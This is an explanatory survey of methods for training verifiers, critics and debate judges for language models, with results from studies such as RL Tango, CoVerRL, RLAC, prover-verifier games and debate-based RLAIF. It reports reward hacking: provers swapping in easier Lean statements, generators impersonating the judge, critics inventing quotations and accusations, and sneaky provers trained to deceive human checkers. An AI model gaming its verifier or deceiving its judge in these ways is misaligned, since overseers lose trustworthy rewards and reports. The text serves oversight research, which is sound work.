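*RL Tango* (2025) trains the verifier alongside the generator, on the generator's latest solutions. The generator solves a mathematics problem in separate steps. The verifier writes a judgment of each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. For a solution with K steps, the rewards are

generator's reward for the answer = 1 if it matches the answer key, 0 otherwise

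generator's reward for each step = 1/K if the verifier judges the step correct, −1/K if not

verifier's reward = 1 if its final verdict matches the answer key's result, 0 otherwise, plus up to 0.8 for keeping to the required format

The verifier learns about correctness only from the answer key. Nobody labels the steps, so its judgments of them can improve only if judging steps well helps it reach the right final verdict. If a solution has a faulty step but still reaches the right number, checking it against the key won't reveal the error.

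Training updates the generator three times for every update of the verifier. Early on, most solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" earns nearly the full reward. The verifier quickly began doing this, and the researchers corrected it by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer. With 900 wrong solutions and 100 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

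The generator started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The baseline had the same data and training algorithm but used only the fixed answer check to reward the generator.

| Benchmark | Fixed answer check | RL Tango |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics benchmarks, average | 37.0% | 46.1% |
| AIME 2025 alone | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Four other reasoning benchmarks, average | 57.6% | 61.1% |

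The doubling on AIME 2025 means six problems solved instead of three, but the average gain was about as large with two other training algorithms. PRIME, an earlier method that also updates its verifier during training, averaged 44.8% in mathematics, while a longer run of RL Tango reached 49.5%.

RL Tango's verifier also improved. ProcessBench tests how well a model finds errors in worked solutions, and its score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The verifier scored 43.9, slightly above the 42.1 of the best earlier model of its size in the comparison. It also beat a general mathematics model with 72 billion parameters by about 5 points on the two hardest parts of the test. But it scored only 53.1 on easy school problems, where the best earlier model scored 70.8.

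To find out what each model contributes, the researchers froze one at a time on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps because the verifier's judgments of individual reasoning steps misled it, and it ended up worse than a generator trained on the answer key alone. With a frozen generator, the verifier soon stopped improving. Training both produced the best generator and the best verifier.

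*RL Tango* attributes some of its robustness to the verifier's written verdicts, which vary from sample to sample and so should be harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues' attacks suggest otherwise, though every verifier they attacked was frozen. *RL Tango*'s experiments don't settle the question, because the verifier had little influence on the generator. In the main runs, the weight on the verifier's step rewards started at 0.1 and shrank to 0.001, partly to prevent reward hacking, so by the end the generator was learning almost entirely from the answer key.

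Researchers can also use an answer key to train a verifier to point out specific faults. In Yu, Imani and colleagues' *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026), a generator fills in a tax form line by line. The verifier either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence, and the generator decides whether to revise the line. The verifier earns 1 for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one, and 0 otherwise, because rewarding every objection would teach it to object persuasively to correct entries. As with the Generative Adversarial Reasoner's discriminator, the quality of the explanation doesn't affect the reward. After training, the verifier missed fewer errors and objected to fewer correct entries, and the completed forms were more accurate than when only the generator was trained with reinforcement learning.

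### CoVerRL and the consensus trap

Developers without an answer key can train a generator with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The generator answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. This works when the most common answer is usually right.

Suppose a model is trained using its own majority answer as the label. The right answer to a question is 45, but the model answers 42 in 60% of its attempts, 45 in 30% and something else in the rest, so the label is 42. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so 42 becomes more common and 45 rarer, and the majority for 42 grows in the next vote. Eventually the model always answers 42 and gets the full reward every time. Training can't reinforce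 the right answer because the model no longer produces it. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*.

The damage is small at first because a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. If the wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong label and correctly receive a reward of 0.

| Stage of training | Answer 42 | Right answer, 45 | Other wrong answers | Rewards an answer key would also give |
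|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 20% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Emerging consensus | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Full consensus | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Pan and colleagues trained a small model with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. In a longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

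CoVerRL adds a verifier, which is the same model as the generator with a different prompt. The generator writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The verifier then checks up to eight of the solutions that gave that answer, and training skips the question unless more than half of them pass. In the example, if the verifier finds fault with five of eight solutions that end in 42, the model doesn't train on 42 in that round, but it doesn't learn that the answer is 45 either. If a question is kept and the verifier rejects one of its solutions, the generator writes six revisions and earns a reward for each one that matches the label.

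The verifier is trained on the vote, with a reward for accepting solutions that have the most common answer and for rejecting a solution that has the least common one. Because the majority is right on most questions, the verifier can learn what sound solutions generally look like and use that to reject the majority answer on a question where it is wrong. This should work for errors that vary from question to question. If the model has the same misconception on every question, the majority answers will reflect it, and training will teach the verifier to accept it.

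Pan and colleagues trained three models on a standard set of competition problems. Both answers and verdicts improved on MATH500, a test set of similar problems.

| Model | Answers right, before training | Answers right, TTRL | Answers right, CoVerRL | Verdicts right, before | Verdicts right, CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 65.1% | 69.0% | 55.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7% | 52.6% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 77.2% |
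| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% | 73.8% | 76.8% | 54.0% | 86.5% |

These results are for the models' first answers. When the models revised the answers they had rejected, each model gained about 3 points. CoVerRL's revised answers beat TTRL's by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 points across four benchmarks.

The rise in correct verdicts partly reflects better answers. After training, 76.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right, so a verifier that accepted all of them would score about 77%. The share of wrong answers the verifier catches is a more useful measure. For Qwen3-1.7B, that share rose from about 22% early in training to nearly 50%, while the verifier wrongly rejected about 5% of correct answers throughout. Where more than a fifth of the attempts agreed on an answer, it caught around 40% of the errors. The accuracy of CoVerRL's labels rose from 75% to 88%, but the verifier still missed about half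 of the errors. The skill also did not always transfer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of correct verdicts rose for the two Qwen models but fell from 56.9% to 55.2% for Pan and colleagues' Llama model.

When the team stopped training the verifier role, Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.6% on MATH500, no better than with TTRL, and revising its answers did not improve them. Without written reasoning, the verifier's output shrank to "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and its accuracy fell.

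The verifier also needs equal numbers of examples to accept and to reject. The team combined TTRL with an existing method of training a model to check and revise its work, but didn't balance the examples. The solutions that reached the majority answer were much alike, while the wrong ones varied widely, and the verifier ended up rejecting everything. The generator then revised even its correct answers, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

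### Self-trained verification: a reference solution trains the verifier

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a full reference solution as the source of its training signal, rather than an answer key, which can show that a solution is wrong but not where. A model that overlooks a missed boundary case in its own proof can often find it when given a correct proof for comparison, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem.

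The method uses the same model as teacher and student, with different prompts. Both receive the problem and the generator's attempt, but only the teacher receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict and an explanation. For each word, training moves the student's probabilities for every possible next word towards the teacher's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The student also earns a reward when its verdict matches the answer key. After training, it checks attempts without reference solutions.

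Wu and Raghunathan used the verifier in a loop where the generator wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the generator tried again if it was rejected, for up to 20 rounds. They tested Qwen3-8B, in both roles, on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. On problems it had occasionally solved, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 trial attempts, the trained verifier brought accuracy to 5.5%, up to twice as high as before. Without a verifier, Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% on the first set and 2.7% on the second.

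The gains were much larger on science problems that Wu and Raghunathan selected in the same way.

| Model and verifier | Problems occasionally solved | Problems never solved in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.6% | 8.0% |

Several more obvious ways of training the verifier brought little or no gain on the mathematics problems. Training it on feedback written by the teacher didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student learned to continue the teacher's sentences but later had to continue its own, which soon included wording it had never trained on. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly. Adding a reward based on GPT-5.2's grade of the feedback had little effect. GPT-5.2 was a substitute for a grader that other researchers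 had trained on human ratings and that Wu and Raghunathan couldn't obtain, so the original grader might work better.

To test the explanations separately from the verdicts, they replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones. On the occasionally solved problems, accuracy was then 5.2 points higher with the untrained model's feedback than with just a statement that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points. The explanations themselves had therefore become more useful, which training on an answer key alone does not directly encourage.

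Wu and Raghunathan next froze the trained verifier and trained a generator inside the loop. Further ordinary RLVR no longer improved this generator, but training in the loop raised the accuracy of its first attempts, made before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the occasionally solved problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the others.

This verifier was frozen, like the one that accepted "{", but the generator had no incentive to fool it because the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the key. Getting the verifier to accept a wrong solution would have ended the loop with no reward. Most of the improvement in first attempts didn't require the trained verifier. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator trained on its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference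 after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

### Proof checkers in the loop

A formal proof checker needs no training. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows, so a generator can't get gibberish accepted, however long it trains.

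Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, built an adversarial loop around Lean. (The name stands for Generative Adversarial Reinforcement Learning and has nothing to do with the Generative Adversarial Reasoner.) One model, the problem setter, combines two existing problems into a harder one, in ordinary language. Another program translates the result into a Lean statement. The prover then writes 16 proofs, and Lean checks them. If p is the share that pass, the problem setter's reward is

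(1 − p) × (1 − m) if at least one proof passes, otherwise 0

where m is the share of proofs in which the prover altered the statement. If nobody alters it, a problem that the prover solves 12 times out of 16 earns the setter 0.25, a problem solved once earns 0.94, and an unsolved one earns nothing. The setter therefore gains by finding problems at the edge of the prover's ability. The prover trains only on problems that it solves in at most half of its attempts.

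The problems became harder over five rounds. The original prover's success rate on them fell from 29.2% to 7.7%, while the trained prover's settled at around 20%. On MiniF2F, a test of 244 school and undergraduate problems, the prover Goedel-Prover-V2 improved from 77.9% to 80.3% with 32 attempts at each problem, a gain of six theorems. Further training on a fixed set of problems left it at 77.5%. On ProofNet, a harder test drawn from undergraduate textbooks, another prover improved from 22.6% to 25.8%, also a gain of six theorems.

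The prover still sometimes replaced the statement with an easier one and proved that instead, and Lean accepted the proof because it was valid. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues reduced the setter's reward as m grew and gave a prover that altered the statement a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. They didn't ban alterations outright because they feared that this would also suppress the prover's ability to correct itself. With the penalties, the share of problems with at least one altered statement among the 16 proofs stayed below 40%. Without them, it climbed from 43% to 74%. In the final tests, every altered statement counted as a failure.

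The formal statement may be wrong even when the prover doesn't change it. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains. A translator might leave out a condition or use the wrong kind of number. For instance, "No number is smaller than 0" is false for the integers but becomes provable if the translator restricts it to the natural numbers. A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its conditions can never all hold. For example, anything follows from the assumption that a number is both even and odd. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five collections of formal problems found 4,833 faults, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

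*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a test with deliberate errors in formal models of games. Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six vacuous statements. Neither check detected when the researchers changed the game's rules in the model or stated a theorem about the wrong goal, because the proofs were still valid for the changed rules or the wrong goal.

Within these limits, Lean can supply the outside check that a majority vote lacks. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that trains on the most common answer only if a model can prove it in Lean. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when trained with a true answer key. A program translated the questions and answers into Lean, and about 15% of the answers that passed were still wrong. Random errors at that rate would mostly slow the generator's learning,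 but the generator could learn to exploit a consistent mistranslation.

People can check the formal statement of a theorem more easily than its proof, because even a theorem with a very long proof usually has a short statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes dividing the work on this basis for results in system identification, the study of how to build mathematical models from measured data. Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the Lean code, Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and the researchers compared each formal statement with the result they had meant to prove.

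## Models rewarded for exposing each other's errors

RL Tango and self-trained verification reward a verifier for reaching the right verdict, while other training games reward a model for its opponent's mistakes. In these games, a critic is rewarded for finding a fault in an answer, or a saboteur for planting one that another model misses. These games also need a referee to decide whether a fault is real.

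### RLAC: checking only the likeliest fault

An eight-sentence biography can contain more than 30 facts, and a program may have to handle infinitely many inputs, so checking every requirement is slow or impossible. In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025), a critic picks out the requirement that an answer is most likely to violate, and an external validator checks only that one.

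The generator sees only the instruction. The critic sees the instruction and the answer, and writes a requirement, for example that the stated birth year is right. The validator returns 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The generator earns that number, and the critic earns 1 only for a valid requirement that the answer fails, so inventing faults doesn't pay. If R(s, a, c) is the validator's ruling on instruction s, answer a and requirement c, the objective is

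maximum over generators of (minimum over critics of (average of R(s, a, c)))

An answer is fully correct when it would pass every check. A perfect critic always picks a check that the answer would fail, if one exists, so an answer that passes the critic's single check would pass them all. If a biography contains 29 true facts and one false one, checking a fact at random finds the error one time in 30, while a perfect critic finds it every time. Real critics are imperfect, so an answer that passes may still contain errors that its critic cannot find.

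The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write biographies and started the critic from the same model. The validator was FactScore, a program that compares facts with Wikipedia.

| Training, eight-sentence biographies | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
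| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that checks every fact, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies. The experiment used FactScore both to check the critic's objections and to grade the final biographies, so a generator that learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes would do well on both.

Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLAC averaged 53.2 and 56.6 on programming, only 0.9 and 0.7 points higher than with a method that runs prepared tests on every program. But RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, 97.5% fewer than the other method's 7.86 million.

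Training with random rulings in place of the validator's lowered the share of correct facts in biographies by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 61.9% to 60.7%. With a frozen critic, the share of correct facts was 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic, while it rose to 21.6 with the learning critic. The generator had learned to avoid the frozen critic's objections by writing fewer facts. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

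### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Researchers can also train a generator to produce convincing errors, then train a verifier on them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied this idea to language models, building on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Kirchner's team wanted solutions that a less capable reader could check.

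The generator, called the prover, solves school mathematics problems with known answers, which determine whether each solution counts as correct. Depending on its prompt, it tries to convince the verifier with either a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role). The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. It sees the problem and the solution, but not the prover's role or the correct answer.

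The prover's reward combines the answer key's ruling with V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch.

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right, V = 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, V = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right or wrong, V at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each round starts by training a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in one round should fail in the next. The prover then trains against this verifier.

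In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and gave her father's age as 75, an error that a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss.

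Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifier, and these needed more training steps to fool it in later rounds. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until the fourth round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. The verifier also got better at choosing a correct solution from sets in which half were wrong. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

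OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less heavily optimised ones. In the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately with each round, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, so the game also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, although the test that showed this was a pilot with design flaws.

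The game produced solutions that people could check, but it improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes dividing the work between two models. The first trains only to solve problems, and then the second, the translator, learns to rewrite those solutions in a form that a weaker model can check.

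### Planting errors for another model to find

In the prover–verifier game, the verifier gives a score but doesn't have to locate the error. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a game in which one role plants an error and another has to explain it. A single model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles.

The Sneaky role receives a mathematics problem and writes a flawed solution. The Diagnosis role receives that solution and the reference answer, and writes a report on what went wrong. A third model, which isn't trained, then tries to correct the solution using the report. The original and corrected solutions are both graded against the reference answer. Sneaky earns its main reward for a wrong answer, and more if Diagnosis misjudges it or the correction fails. Diagnosis earns its main reward for stating correctly whether the solution is wrong, and more if its report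 leads to a successful correction. Its explanation therefore affects its reward, unlike the explanations in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner.

Zou and colleagues had five models without this training try to correct the planted errors, using either their own reports or the trained model's. OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected 35.6% of the errors with its own reports and 67.0% with the trained model's. DeepSeek V3 corrected 53.2% and 70.0%, respectively. However, the trained model works from the reference answer in its Diagnosis role, so its reports could reveal that answer to the model making the correction. The experiments therefore don't show how well the trained model would find errors without the reference answer.

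The choice of opponent changed the kind of errors that Sneaky planted. When it trained against Diagnosis, the five models failed to correct 56.2% of its errors. They failed to correct 38.5% when it trained against an off-the-shelf reward model and 27.4% when it had no opponent. Nearly 95% of the solutions aimed at the reward model contained a giveaway, such as an open admission of the mistake, because the reward model scored such solutions highly. Training against an opponent that had to find the error rewarded Sneaky for removing these clues.

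A model can also practise recovering from planted errors. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) cut off a correct solution partway and have one model play two roles. In the first, it sees the next tenth of the solution and rewrites it with a misleading step. In the second, it sees only the corrupted version and must reach the right answer. Whichever role succeeds, judged by the final answer, gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.

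At first the solver almost never recovered from the corrupted text, so nearly every attempt received a reward of 0 and reinforcement learning had few successes to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore showed the model the clean and corrupted passages side by side, had it write a short repair, and trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the corrupted text. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the training made reasoning more robust to corrupted text and often improved accuracy on ordinary problems.

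### Debate before a weaker judge

All these games use some form of reference answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions that have no reference answer and are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

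The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that a faster service takes two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can check the last claim. If the assumption holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because its opponent can expose any lie.

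A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge a long time, such as how many primes there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but suppose Alice claims 26. The rules also require her to say how many of these are up to 50, which leaves the rest in the upper half. The true counts for the two halves are 15 and 10, and hers add up to 26, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After at most seven rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

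Irving and colleagues proved more generally that a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. A judge who only checks one model's answer is limited to the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check.

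They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole picture, argued for different digits and revealed pixels one at a time. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't change its value, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a compelling lie may defeat the right answer on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better.

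### Arguments that hide their flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always work out which half is wrong. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, Barnes described a harder case, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Exactly one step is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the argument is wrong and still have only a 1% chance of challenging the false step.

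One reply, called doubly-efficient debate, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a human can judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, but the debate loses the brevity that made it useful.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false step to estimating the probability that each step is true. Alice then picks one estimate and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. Suppose one of the 100 steps is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. If Bob gives every step a 99% probability, his estimates are right on average, and Alice can't reliably find a bad one. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so Alice's conclusion fails.

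This rule can also defeat an honest argument. If all 100 steps are true, each of Bob's estimates is off by just one percentage point, which gives Alice almost nothing to challenge, but together the estimates defeat her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't have this condition. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 version corrects it. The theorem treats human judgments on the smallest questions as correct, so it offers no protection when those judgments are wrong.

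### Whether judges become more accurate

The games differ in what settles a dispute, and therefore in which errors can get past the referee.

| Game | What settles a dispute | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Wikipedia, or a reference program | Faults the critic doesn't name, and faults the reference shares |
| Prover–verifier game, Hide and Seek | An answer key | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
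| Debate | The judge's own knowledge and reasoning | Any falsehood the judge believes |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts early experiments in which people answered questions about long stories they hadn't read, and one or two rounds of debate didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The 2023 study used longer debates in which the debaters could quote the story, and judges did better than in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

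*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, summarises later work with language models. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see, rather than from exposing each other's bad arguments. Training debaters against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy by about 4%.

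Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate in October 2026 without giving the debaters hidden information (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

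| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is still poor for anyone who needs a reliable verdict, since guessing would be right half the time. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Letting several language models deliberate or vote didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When the models on a panel were all alike, the only judge with the right belief gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong belief corrected it. The opposite happened on mixed panels.

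In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a language model acting as a judge. One model writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic, which is free to agree, assesses it. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then rules on whether the solution is correct. The researchers scored these rulings against the true results using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also read samples of correct rulings to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

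| Debaters and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

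In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A simpler prompt also reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique could replace a full debate with less computation.

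Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two advisers resolve their differences step by step. Compared with debate, it raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3%, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. The stronger judges may have learned something from the conflict.

### When the judge's ruling becomes the reward

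Debaters can learn which arguments fool a judge, just as a generator can learn to exploit a frozen verifier. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge was a frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

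The generator receives a problem and writes a solution. The critic receives both and writes a critique. The judge receives all three and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The reward doesn't depend on the true answers, but the researchers used them to measure what the model was learning.

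| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop. By 30% of the way through this training, about 90% of the generator's solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. Critics that didn't train alongside the generator brought no improvement over the judge alone, much as the frozen critic failed in *RLAC*.

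The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator rebut the critic restored much of the lost accuracy, although the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations.

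One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for confirming them. The judge in this game rewards any accusation it finds convincing, including false ones, which *RLAC*'s validator would not have rewarded.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic by itself, using true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict.

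## What happens when models train on each other's unfiltered outputs

A verifier, critic or judge checks a model's output before it is used for training, but much of the material that new models train on has passed no such check. People publish chatbot answers and generated pictures online. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that developers routinely train on data scraped from the web, so future models will probably learn from other models' outputs. The results below show what happens when developers don't filter this material first.

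### One model retrained on its own samples

Suppose the real data are numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model fits a Gaussian to 100 of these numbers by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. It then generates 100 new numbers for a second model to fit in the same way, and so on, with no more real data.

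The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with 100 numbers the fitted variance averages 99% of the variance of the Gaussian that produced them. Each round multiplies the average variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value, and it continues to shrink towards zero.

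Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the variance at 1 when averaged across runs, but most runs still lose variety. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds, while a few runs end with a very large variance. The mean also drifts. Each round moves it by a random amount whose square averages 0.01, so after 100 rounds its expected squared distance from the true mean is 1, as large as the original variance. Later rounds contain no real data to pull it back.

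Rare items can disappear even sooner. Suppose someone's true birthday appears once in a million sentences, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of a million sentences from the model still has a 37% chance of omitting the birthday, in which case the next model can't learn it from that sample. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because an item that appears once in a billion sentences has the same 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a billion.

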